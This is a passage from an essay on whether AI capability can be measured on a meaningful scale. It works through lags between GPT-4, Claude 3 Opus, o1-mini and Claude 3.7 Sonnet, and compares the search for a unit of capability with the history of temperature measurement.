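- Do models that are better at one kind of task also tend to be better at another?
- On tasks that AI can already do, how much cheaper or faster is it than a person?

Four models from the paper by Ho and colleagues illustrate the first question. The last two columns relabel their capability scores, C.

| Model | Developer | Release | C | e^C | 1 − e^(−C) |
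|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 1.60 | 4.95 | 0.798 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 1.67 | 5.31 | 0.812 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 2.16 | 8.67 | 0.885 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 2.22 | 9.21 | 0.891 |

Claude 3 Opus was the first Anthropic model in the paper's list to reach GPT-4's level, 12 months after GPT-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first to reach o1-mini's level, 5 months after o1-mini. These lags are the same in all three columns and under any other increasing transformation, because such transformations don't change the order of the models.

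We can even compare developers' speeds this way, as long as they cover the same stretch of the axis. OpenAI took 18 months to get from GPT-4's level to o1-mini's. Anthropic took 11 months from first matching GPT-4 to first matching o1-mini. Anthropic therefore covered that stretch faster on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. But we can't tell from these dates whether either company moved faster over this stretch than over the next, because we would need to compare the lengths of the two stretches.

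A lag still depends on ranking the models correctly. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are only 0.07 units apart, well within the uncertainty. If GPT-4 was better, the first Anthropic model to match it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the lag was 15 months. Capability also rises in steps as models are released, so the lag varies with the level we choose. A release date may also be months after the developer finished training. Vaintrob adds that catching up means little on a saturated benchmark.

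### Specific questions or a better theory?

If so many questions need no unit of capability, perhaps we should stop asking how fast "AI capability" is growing. Vaintrob advises against turning everything into a single number. She would rather compare sample outputs from two models, track important milestones, and ask which kinds of AI system will matter first and what will hold them back.

Lewis recommends something similar for now. To find out whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, for example, he would look at incidents, insurance premiums, newly discovered software flaws, tests of hacking ability and expert testimony. This evidence is also hard to interpret, but people who disagree about how to weigh it would be arguing about attacks and losses rather than the spacing of an index.

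He still thinks the general idea has meaning. Nobody can define a happy childhood exactly, but measuring it by the value of the birthday presents would clearly be wrong, so the phrase must mean something. We can also sometimes compare gaps without a unit. For example, the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. If our judgements about AI models were this clear, we could at least say which of two advances was bigger.

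Temperature also began as a rough sense of more and less, which gives some hope of finding a real unit for AI capability. AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists who study people, because they can repeat a test as often as they like and remove parts of a system to see what changes. Training loss also falls with compute in an almost lawlike way, and Lewis wonders whether effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) could do for capability what the ideal heat engine did for temperature. He also suggests that researchers might break economic work into elementary actions and build a measure of capability from those.

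There are considerable obstacles to measuring AI capability the way we measure temperature. Different thermometers disagreed by modest amounts, whereas the ECI and METR's time horizons follow curves of different shapes. AI has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water, because designers keep making new tests to suit the latest models. People also agreed fairly well about what was hot and cold before they had thermometers, but they disagree widely about how capable AI is.

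The regular relation between compute and loss is only part of what a theory of capability needs. The theory would also have to connect loss to what a model can do, in a way that holds across many kinds of task and gives a reason to prefer one spacing over its logarithm. Researchers can use lags, costs and milestones while they pursue such a theory.
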